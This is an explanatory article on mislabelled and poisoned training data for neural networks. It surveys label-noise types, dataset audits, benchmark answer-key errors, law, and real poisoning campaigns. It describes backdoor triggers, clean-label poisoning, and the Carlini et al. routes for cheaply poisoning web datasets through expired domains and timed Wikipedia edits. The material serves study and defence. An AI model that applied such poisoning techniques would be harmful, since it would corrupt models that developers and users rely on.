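# Data-centric AI and dirty datasets: how mislabelled and poisoned examples harm deep neural networks

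## What dirty datasets are and why attention moved from models to data

A dirty dataset is a set of training examples for an AI system, some of which are wrong. A tired annotator might label a photograph of a husky "wolf" by accident, or somebody might plant bad examples to make the finished system misbehave. The term is used mostly for data that trains deep neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind image recognition, translation and chatbots, because these networks get almost all of their behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Data-centric AI is the effort to improve such systems by working on their data instead of their architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections.

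A mislabelled example has a wrong label by accident. A poisoned example is one that someone added or altered to change what the trained model does. "Dirty example" covers both, and many papers use "dirty sample" instead.

### How an error becomes part of the task

To train a network to classify images, a developer collects $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an input such as a photograph and $y_i$ is a label such as "husky". The network contains a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters $\theta$, and for every input it outputs a probability for each possible label. Training changes the parameters step by step to lower the average loss:

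$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The loss is small when the network gives a high probability to the recorded label, whether or not that label is correct. If a photograph of a husky is labelled "wolf", training will push the network towards answering "wolf".

A wrong label also produces large corrections during training, and the largest occur on inputs that the network would otherwise get right. Suppose a partly trained network gives the husky photograph a probability of 0.90 for "husky" and 0.05 for "wolf". With the correct label, "husky", the loss is $-\ln 0.90$, about 0.11. With the wrong label, "wolf", it is $-\ln 0.05$, about 3.0. The correction to the network's score for the recorded label is proportional to one minus that label's current probability, so it is proportional to 0.10 with the correct label and to 0.95 with the wrong one.

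Whether a mislabelled example does lasting damage depends on the other examples. If hundreds of similar photographs carry the label "husky", their combined effect on the model usually outweighs the error. But a large network can also memorize an example that doesn't match the rest, meaning it fits that example individually without learning a pattern that carries over to new inputs. Errors in the test data distort the measurement of how good the model is, but don't change the model itself.

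### Mislabelled examples and poisoned examples

A mislabelled example is a pair $(x, \tilde{y})$ in which the input $x$ is unchanged but the label $\tilde{y}$ differs from the correct label $y^*$. Together, such examples make up label noise, which researchers classify by where the wrong labels fall.

Symmetric noise spreads label errors evenly over all the other classes. With $K$ classes and an error rate of $\varepsilon$, each wrong class gets a share of $\varepsilon/(K-1)$. In a set of handwritten digits with 9% symmetric noise, 1% of the threes are labelled "0", another 1% are labelled "1", and so on for the other wrong digits. Asymmetric noise falls mostly on particular classes. Annotators might label a fifth of all wolves as huskies but rarely give a wolf the label of an unrelated class. In both cases the chance of an error depends only on the true class. With input-dependent noise it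 also depends on the individual input, so a distant grey wolf in a snowstorm is labelled "husky" far more often than a wolf in close-up. Real annotators presumably make mostly this kind of error, which is also the hardest to imitate in a laboratory.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) added label noise in two ways for *DataCLUE*, a benchmark for cleaning Chinese text datasets. If a dataset was clean to begin with, they picked 40% of the examples at random and gave each a new label. Their "random flip" picks the new label from the full list with equal probability, which is symmetric noise. Their "hard flip" picks from the five labels that a model scores as most likely for the text, so the wrong label is plausible for that particular sentence. In such experiments, the share of labels replaced can be higher than the share that end up wrong. If the new label is drawn evenly from all ten classes in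 a dataset, including the true one, replacing 40% of the labels makes only 36% wrong.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its taxonomy of attacks, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. The best-known form is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. A backdoor example is usually a pair $(T(x), t)$, where $T$ adds the trigger to the input $x$ and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. For instance, an attacker could add a small yellow square to the corner of wolf photographs and label them "husky". A network trained on enough of these learns to associate the yellow square with "husky", but still classifies ordinary photographs as before. In text, the trigger can be a word, a sentence or a writing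 style, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

A backdoor attacker has to tamper with both the training data and the input meant to set off the backdoor. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both. Other poisoning attacks need no trigger and may aim to make the model fail on one particular input or perform worse overall.

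In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example has a correct label, so searching for wrong labels won't find it. This method suits an attacker who can upload photographs but can't control how annotators label them, a restriction NIST calls "label limit". The attacker might upload photographs of huskies with a yellow square in the corner. An annotator will correctly label them "husky", and the dataset will then contain an association between the square and the class.

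An attacker can also flip labels and leave the inputs alone, producing a pair $(x, \tilde{y})$ that looks exactly like an honest mistake. The pair is poisoned because the attacker intended the error, but that intent can't be detected from any single example. Li and colleagues describe label flipping as degrading a model's overall performance, while backdoors cause misbehaviour on chosen inputs and preserve accuracy on clean ones.

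### The campaign for data-centric AI

For most of the 2010s, researchers measured progress by designing new models and comparing their scores on the same fixed benchmark datasets. Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023) object in *Data-centric AI* that this approach "trusts too much in data", because if a benchmark has flaws, a higher score may only mean that the model fits those flaws better.

The shift in emphasis began fairly definitely in 2021, when Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI and the machine-vision company Landing AI, started a campaign for what he called data-centric AI. The two companies ran an accompanying competition, which accepted submissions from 17 June to 4 September 2021, according to Analytics India Magazine. Its rules reversed those of the usual contest. Bescond, one of the winners, recounts in *How I Won the First Data-centric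 AI Competition* that everyone received the same fixed model and 1,500 handwritten Roman numerals, and could improve the result only by changing the dataset, up to a cap of 10,000 images. Many entries did much more than correct errors. Cavusoglu, Eryuksel and Altinuc (2021), for example, worked on the diversity of the images and added more for the difficult classes, especially images similar to those the model might get wrong.

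Surveys followed once the phrase had caught on. Zha and colleagues define data-centric AI as the systematic techniques developers use to build, repeatedly improve and maintain the data for an AI system. Their definition includes building training data, designing test data and maintaining both over time, so cleaning is one task among many. Steven Whang and colleagues surveyed the same field in 2023 from the perspective of database research, focusing mainly on data collection, cleaning and robust training.

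An early paper by Xu and colleagues opened by claiming that data-centric AI had "proven to be more effective" while model-centric work was delivering "fewer and fewer benefits". Their experiments cannot support that comparison because they kept the model fixed, as Ng's competition did, and so did not test what a better model would have achieved. Cleaning accounted for little of the gain they found. Deleting the 100 examples most likely to be mislabelled raised their macro-F1 score (an average over classes on a scale to 100) from 72.78 to 73.32, while adding written definitions of the labels to the training data raised it to 78.22.

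Another objection is that none of this is new. Statisticians and database researchers have long worried about bad records. In 1976, Ivan Fellegi and David Holt published a systematic method for finding and repairing inconsistent survey answers. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate each observer's error rate when several observers judge the same cases and the right answers are unknown. NIST traces the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Zha and colleagues concede that many of the relevant topics "are not new", and give as an example feature selection, which researchers have studied for decades.

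The reply seems right about the techniques, but the campaign changed the status of the work, which many researchers had treated as a chore to finish before the real research began. The opposition between data and models was probably always exaggerated. Zha and colleagues themselves expect future progress to come from designing the two together, since the best data for one model may not be the best for another.

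### Why language models raised the stakes

A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, is first trained on an enormous body of text. Each input is a stretch of text, and its label is the next token (a word or piece of a word), so no annotator is needed. "Mislabelled" therefore no longer has a simple meaning. If a web page contains a false statement, its next-token labels are still accurate, and the model learns the falsehood just as it learns the spelling.

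Most of this text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. To tamper with a web-scale dataset, an attacker may only need to put up a page and wait for the next collection run, rather than break in or bribe someone as they would for an image dataset on a company's own server. NIST lists the internet data used in large-scale training among the things attackers can manipulate. There is too much text for developers to read it all, so they depend on automatic filters.

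After this first stage, developers train the model further on smaller sets of questions with reference answers, and on judgements about which of two answers is better. Paid contractors write many of these, under time pressure and sometimes outside their competence. Other models write a growing share, which is cheap, but a model that gets a point wrong tends to get it wrong the same way each time, whereas the errors of a thousand different annotators would partly cancel out. At this stage "mislabelled" again has a clear meaning, namely that the reference answer is wrong.

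A few organisations train large models from scratch and many others adapt them, so a defect in the original data can affect products whose makers never saw that data. NIST says this reliance on pre-trained models increases vulnerability to attack. It adds that nobody has security proofs for the widely used learning algorithms like those that exist for some cryptography. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat them.

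### What law and official guidance require

The most specific legal rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring (Annex III), and systems inside products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I).

*Article 10*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires developers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and testing data that are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose and, "to the best extent possible", complete and without errors. It lists labelling and cleaning among the practices they must manage. A recital, or explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, clarifies in the text published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute that this quality standard covers the data "including the labels".

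The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attempts to manipulate the training data, which it calls "data poisoning". The Act thus covers both kinds of dirty example, in separate places and with different tests.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them shortly before that date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if they are substantially modified, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under a new provision in the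 Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, a high-risk system that falls under the EU's separate Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions there counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

The Act sets no numerical limit on errors. Technical standards could set one, but the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one standard for high-risk systems as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

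The Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which include large language models, has been in force since 2 August 2025. Annex XI, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces, requires developers to document where their training data came from and how they curated it, for example by cleaning and filtering. This is only a duty to keep a record, so a developer could satisfy it by accurately documenting a poor cleaning process.

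Official guidance in the United States is voluntary, and NIST describes its taxonomy that way. The taxonomy mainly gives security staff and machine-learning researchers a common vocabulary. In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies abroad, published advice on securing the data behind AI systems. It covers risks in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and gradual data drift, and it recommends that organisations track where data came from and verify that nobody has altered it.

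### Four measures on one toy dataset

Nearly every experiment on dirty data reports one or more of four numbers. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training photographs of huskies and wolves, of which 950 are clean and 30 are mislabelled. An attacker made the remaining 20, which show wolves with a yellow square in the corner and are labelled "husky". The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, which here is 2%.

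The developer trains a model on all 1,000 photographs and tests it on 200 new ones, 100 of each animal. It gets 92 of the huskies and 92 of the wolves right, so its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs it classifies correctly, is 184 out of 200, or 92%. The developer then adds the yellow square to the 100 wolf test photographs, and the model classifies 95 of them as huskies. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, is therefore 95%. This rate excludes the test huskies because "husky" is the right answer for them. The model classified eight of the wolves as huskies even without the square, so the trigger does not account for all 95. A developer who checks only clean accuracy sees 92% and has no reason to suspect an attack.

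The other two numbers describe a detector, a method that flags training examples as probably dirty. Suppose that one gives this result on the 1,000 training photographs:

| Training photographs | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 950 | 38 | 912 |
| Mislabelled | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Poisoned | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 78 | 922 |

The true positive rate is the share of dirty examples that the detector flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it wrongly flags, here 38 out of 950, or 4%. Even with this low false positive rate, almost half of the 78 flagged photographs are clean, because the dataset has far more clean photographs than dirty ones. If only one photograph in the thousand were dirty, the same rate would produce about 40 false alarms while looking for it.

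The combined figure of 80% also covers two different detection rates, 93% for the mislabelled photographs and 60% for the poisoned ones. If the developer deletes everything the detector flagged, eight poisoned photographs remain among 922, and only retraining can show whether eight are enough to keep the backdoor working.

Evidence about dirty datasets comes from several kinds of work. Audits of real datasets show how many errors exist and what kind they are, but seldom how much harm they do. Controlled experiments measure the harm, because researchers insert the errors themselves and know where they are, but artificial errors may do more or less harm than real ones. Theory can show how much corruption any method could withstand, under assumptions that deep networks often fail to meet. Tests of detectors count hits and false alarms, usually on errors that researchers planted. Retraining on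 cleaned data comes closest to showing what a developer wants to know, but at the scale of current language models it is too expensive for all but a few people outside the large companies.

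## Observation: wrong labels and poison found in real datasets

Finding out exactly how many labels in a large dataset are wrong requires people to check every label, which is usually too expensive. Auditors therefore use a program to pick out suspicious examples and ask people to check only those. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the best-known audit of this kind, examined ten datasets that researchers use to compare models.

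### Errors in ten standard test sets

Their program used confident learning, a method for finding labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. The researchers sent the flagged examples to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where five workers reviewed each one. Each worker saw the recorded label and the label the model predicted, and chose one, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five supported the recorded label, the example counted as an error. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, which have millions of examples, workers checked a random sample of the flagged ones and the researchers extrapolated from the result.

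| Dataset | Content | Share of checked flags confirmed | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | tiny photographs, 10 classes | 20% | 0.54% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 88% | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 90% | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs, 256 classes | 19% | 1.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 73% | 3.90% |
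| ImageNet (validation set) | photographs, 1,000 classes | 54% | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | tiny photographs, 100 classes | 26% | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | quick sketches | 75% | 10.12% |

The ten datasets have an average error rate of 3.3%, and workers confirmed about half of the flagged errors on average. Northcutt and colleagues call 3.3% a lower bound because workers never saw the errors that the program didn't flag.

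To estimate how many wrong labels they had missed, the researchers had experts review 1,934 ImageNet photographs, about half of which the program had not flagged. The experts spent 67 seconds on each label, compared with five seconds for the Mechanical Turk workers, and judged 16% of the unflagged photographs mislabelled. Since 89% of the validation set was unflagged, these errors add about 14 percentage points to ImageNet's estimated error rate, bringing it close to 20%.

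Both figures use a broad definition of error. In more than half of the unflagged "errors", the experts thought both the recorded label and the alternative applied, as they might for a photograph of a computer on a desk. Only 3.2% of the unflagged photographs should clearly have had the alternative label instead. The original count is also broad, since 552 of the 725 errors in IMDB were reviews on which the five workers reached no majority. The 3.3% is therefore a lower bound on labels that a careful reader could dispute, and the share that is plainly wrong may be smaller.

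When annotators make the same mistake consistently, a model trained on their labels makes it too, with high confidence, so confident learning can miss the mistake. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes an audit of scanned documents that lawyers had collected for litigation and non-specialists had later sorted into categories. Seven annotators spent about two years on the review and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. Confident learning had estimated between 2.0% and 6.0%, and had caught at most 23% of the wrong labels.

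The error rate also depends on the unit being counted. CoNLL-2003 is a collection of news text in which annotators marked the names of people, places and organisations. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) compares the dataset's labels with a corrected version and reports an error rate of 1.20% over 301,353 words and punctuation marks. Most of these are not part of any name and are easy to label, so the rate among names is presumably higher.

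### Whether the errors change which model wins

Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet models before and after correcting the labels, and at the actual error rates the rankings were largely the same.

On the mislabelled photographs alone, however, correcting the labels changed the rankings greatly. NASNet, a large network, ranked first of the 34 against the original wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. This is probably because annotators' mistakes follow patterns that larger networks are better at learning. If so, a higher benchmark score can partly reflect a network's ability to predict those mistakes.

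Selection bias probably affects this result. The program's suggestions for ImageNet came from a ResNet-50, and a photograph entered the comparison only if workers preferred the label that this network suggested. This favours models that resemble ResNet-50, which itself rose to second place.

The researchers then removed correctly labelled photographs at random, so that the mislabelled ones made up a growing share of the test, starting at 2.9%. At about 9%, the small ResNet-18 scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, while ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original ones. On CIFAR-10, the ranking of two other networks reversed in a similar way after the share rose by five percentage points. A company with a noisier dataset than ImageNet could therefore pick the wrong model. However, this simulation reuses the same few mislabelled photographs at every step, and a dataset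 that really had 9% errors would contain different ones.

### Paying people to label the same images again

Audits count the errors that remain after a dataset's makers finish quality control, while re-annotation shows how many errors people make before it. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid Mechanical Turk workers a base rate of three cents per ten images to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Three workers labelled each image, and the researchers treated the original labels as correct.

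In CIFAR-10, a single worker mislabelled about 18% of the images, and a majority vote of three workers reduced this to 9.03%. At least one worker was wrong on 40.21% of the images. The researchers also released a deliberately bad version of the dataset, called "worst", which gives each of those images a wrong label. CIFAR-100 was harder to label. Each image was labelled by one worker, and 40.20% of the labels named the wrong class out of 100, while 25.60% fell in the wrong one of the 20 broader groups.

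These are error rates for cheap labels on 32-by-32-pixel images, not for the labels in the original datasets, but they give some evidence about the originals. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the CIFAR-10 images, and at least one was wrong on 40.21%. These add up to slightly more than 100%, so on about 0.5% of the images all three must have chosen the same label, which differed from the official one. Some of those official labels are probably wrong, and 0.5% is close to the 0.54% error rate that the audit found in the CIFAR-10 test set.

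The mistakes followed patterns. Workers confused trucks and cars with each other in roughly 25–30% of cases, and mostly mistook animals for other animals. Different workers also mislabelled the same images. If their mistakes had been independent, a vote would have left at most 8.3% of labels wrong, less than the 9.03% observed. Wei and colleagues tested this more formally and concluded that the noise depended on the input. Experiments with symmetric noise therefore imitate errors that human annotators seldom make.

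Some training sets contain many wrong labels because nobody corrected them. An overview of existing datasets lists estimated label error rates of 38% for Clothing1M, a set of a million images of clothes, and 20% for Food-101N, a set of 310,000 images of food. Both estimates come from subsets with verified labels.

### Wrong answers in language model benchmarks

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects that nearly every developer of language models used for years. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2025 that 6.49% of its questions contain errors, as cited in *Jais 3* (2026), a paper presenting an Arabic-centred language model. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance compared the answers of 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and found 63 wrong answer keys among 69 disputed questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions*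 (2026). Those 63 are only 1.2% of the questions compared, but this is compatible with the higher estimate because a search for disputed answer keys will miss unclear questions and any error that the models share.

The Jais developers audited their own Arabic benchmarks by reviewing the questions that strong models got wrong. They removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% for a benchmark about culture to 18.2% for one about medicine. Translated benchmarks were especially affected, because translation can change which answer is correct.

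Difficult questions are harder to check. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions meant to test the limits of the best models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts, models and internal reviewers check them all. They passed 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. A question could fall into the 73% that were revised or marked uncertain because its answer was wrong, because its wording was ambiguous, or because nobody available could settle it. The eight models tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version. On questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points.

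Programming benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, each approved by three experts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. Most often, the tests required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name.

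The 59.4% applies only to problems chosen because a model struggled with them. It comes to about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full benchmark is flawed. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed problems could account for most of what models still got wrong. Some scores were also too high, because some models had seen the published solutions in training and passed tests that should have been nearly impossible. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

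In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) traced many such errors to older datasets whose labels later benchmarks had copied unchanged. The same labels can end up in the data for reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. Land flagged suspicious questions using a method adapted from the statistics of school exams. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions.

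When a label is a judgement, the measured error rate depends heavily on the checker. HH-RLHF is a public dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of the dataset's 8,552 test pairs, in which a program flagged 450 pairs and three models then judged the human choices. One model confirmed 191 errors, at least two agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. The models differed mainly in how bad a choice had to be for them to label it an error.

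### How cheaply an outsider could have altered web datasets

None of these audits would find examples poisoned by a skilled attacker, who has every reason to make them look normal. Researchers can still measure how easy it would have been to poison a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) did this for two routes of attack.

The first route uses expired web domains. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user has to download the images. If the domain behind an address has expired, anyone can buy it and serve a different image. At prices from July 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers bought six domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have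 poisoned, but they returned error messages instead.

The second route uses Wikipedia, whose text is in most language models' training data. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month, and a snapshot keeps whatever is on the page at that moment. For the English edition, the snapshot program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach article $i$ from the previous snapshot:

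$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the start of the current snapshot, and the bracketed terms are the times when the previous snapshot reached article $i$ and when it began. The estimate was usually right to within about half an hour. About a third of reversions took more than an hour, so the researchers calculated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For the other language editions they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they accept that blocks on suspicious accounts would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

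This weakness is only partly fixed. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six of the image datasets added cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal any change to a file. The most popular download tool gained an option to check them. But the check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched their original hash, so a developer who requires a match loses most of the data. Three large datasets published after the warning have no such hashes.

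Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem. Carlini and colleagues proposed that it take snapshots in random order or hold them back for review, but they do not report that it has adopted either measure. They had no similar remedy for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many language model developers use, because nobody reviews the web as a whole. Nobody seems to have made a later measurement on this scale.

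They also looked for signs that someone had already used the first route by searching two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found only a speculator who was showing advertisements.

### What real campaigns have achieved

Public reports of "poisoned AI" often confuse poisoning in the strict sense, which changes a model's parameters through training, with what can happen when a chatbot searches the web and repeats a false page it has just read. Repeating the page leaves the parameters unchanged. It is also much easier to demonstrate, and it ends when the page disappears from the search results.

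Tay, the most often cited case, is hard to classify. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in March 2016, and users set out to make it say offensive things. It did so within hours, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Tay posted some of the worst messages because users told it to repeat their words. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but never published enough detail to show how much Tay had learned from its users and how much it was echoing.

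Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, lets artists alter their pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns wrong associations. It worked on models that the researchers trained themselves. Many artists downloaded it, but nobody has publicly shown that it damaged a commercial model.

Poison Fountain, a campaign that appeared in January 2026, asks website owners to direct AI companies' crawlers to corrupted text, including computer code with subtle bugs. Here too, the attempt is public but its effect on any model is unknown. Developers filter what their crawlers collect, and they can use the source the campaign advertises to identify what to exclude.

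A Reddit group called r/poison, founded the same month, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The group reportedly got the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Such summaries draw on current web pages, so this doesn't show that any model had changed.

The largest known campaign is Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that chatbots repeated its narratives a third of the time, as summarised in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. NewsGuard, as quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), says the network infiltrates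 the chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning what they find when they search, although both titles attribute the problem to training data.

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, provides better evidence on training. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. This is still a tiny fraction of an archive that adds about two billion pages a month. Pravda material can also arrive indirectly through Wikipedia, where DFRLab's earlier *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network.

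It is unknown whether those pages have changed a model. The lab worked with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta whose training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda wrote most of its articles, so the lab tested older propaganda instead. The model was given the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and it completed the text almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

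The model had clearly memorized the article. That doesn't show the "permanent compromise" DFRLab warns of, because a model can recite a text without drawing on it when someone asks about Ukraine. Being in the archive doesn't guarantee that a text is memorized, either. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, and the lab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. Pages from a Chinese network called Glassbridge load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archived copies are mostly empty.

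The strongest evidence that planted text has changed how commercial models behave comes from ordinary fraud. In November 2024 a man asked ChatGPT for a program to trade cryptocurrency. The code sent his wallet's private key to a scam website, and he lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes. The scammers had spread instructions for their fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust.

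In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was an isolated case. They took known scam pages, had a model write innocent programming requests on the same subjects, and gave these requests to four commercial models without access to web search. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious web address. The researchers then collected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious addresses and tried them on seven newer models, which did the same in 12.9% to 47.3% of cases. These higher rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the requests were chosen for having already produced malicious addresses.

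The models had no search tool, so the addresses almost certainly came from their training data, although Chen and colleagues infer this from the output and could not inspect the data itself. A model might occasionally invent an address that a scammer happens to own, but that could hardly explain so many. It is less clear whether the scammers meant to poison the models. They may have been trying only to fool human programmers, and the addresses may have ended up in the training data by accident.

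### What practitioners report

Interviews and surveys can reveal data problems that companies don't publish. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building AI for areas such as health, farming and credit. They called problems that begin in the data and cause growing trouble later "data cascades", which often go unnoticed until the system is in use. Of the 53 practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one. Common causes were a lack of expertise in the subject, poor documentation, and career incentives that reward work on models over work on data. The sample was small and chosen for high-stakes projects, so the 92% is not a reliable estimate for the whole industry.

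Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations, who most often named poisoning as the attack that worried them most, partly because of what happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Of the 28 organisations, 25 said they lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems. The interviews show concern and poor preparation, but they don't measure how often attacks happen.

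In a 2025 survey by the compliance company IO, 26% of about 3,000 security managers in Britain and the United States said their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the previous year. This is hard to reconcile with the handful of documented cases. The figure is better evidence of what managers believe than of what has happened to their models, because many respondents may have counted any bad data or misleading chatbot answer as poisoning, and few companies could prove a real attack on their training data. IO also sells services for managing such risks.

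### Why few confirmed attacks is weak evidence

Backdoors are harder to find than mislabelled photographs because they can stay hidden for as long as the attacker keeps the trigger secret. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, and a company that discovers an attack has good reasons to keep quiet. If each successful attack had a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance that the public had heard of none after 50 attacks would still be $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%.

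The 1% is invented, and the true figure could be far higher or lower. A search for a particular trace is stronger evidence because it has a real chance of finding something. The search for repurchased domains was of this kind, but it covered one method in two datasets and ended in 2022. The public record is also biased towards attackers who want attention, such as activists, and those whose victims notice, such as thieves. Someone who planted a backdoor for later use would be in neither group.

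## Experiments with wrong labels in image classifiers

Most experiments on the harm from wrong labels use image datasets such as MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers add label errors at a known rate and compare networks trained on the altered labels with networks trained on the original ones.

### Fitting labels that mean nothing

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with one drawn at random from the ten classes. A small version of the image network Inception still reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 training images. The researchers had expected training to stall or slow down a lot, because the new labels had nothing to do with the images. On test images the network scored 9.78%, about what guessing would give, compared with about 86% when it was trained on the true labels.

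The result also held on the much larger ImageNet dataset, where a bigger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels spread over 1,000 classes. Random labels took only a little longer to fit than true ones. Even with standard measures against overfitting switched on, the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels.

Zhang and colleagues then randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels and gradually increased the share. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training labels every time, while the test error rose steadily towards 90%, so a developer who looked only at training accuracy would not see the harm.

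### Patterns first, exceptions later

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy throughout training. Accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted all its training labels, then fell as it fitted the rest. The researchers concluded that networks learn simple shared patterns first and memorize afterwards.

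They also trained 100 networks from different random starting points for one epoch (one pass through the training data). With real data, nearly every network classified many of the same images correctly and many others incorrectly. With random data, the images differed much less in difficulty. This suggests that the easy images are those that share a pattern with many others.

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) give a more exact timetable for memorization. They trained a small network on MNIST for 200 epochs with different amounts of symmetric noise, ten times at each level. They count a mislabelled image as memorized if the network predicts its wrong label.

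| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of the best | 10% memorized by epoch | Half memorized by epoch | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | – | – | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 11 | 18 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 12 | 20 | 65.9% |
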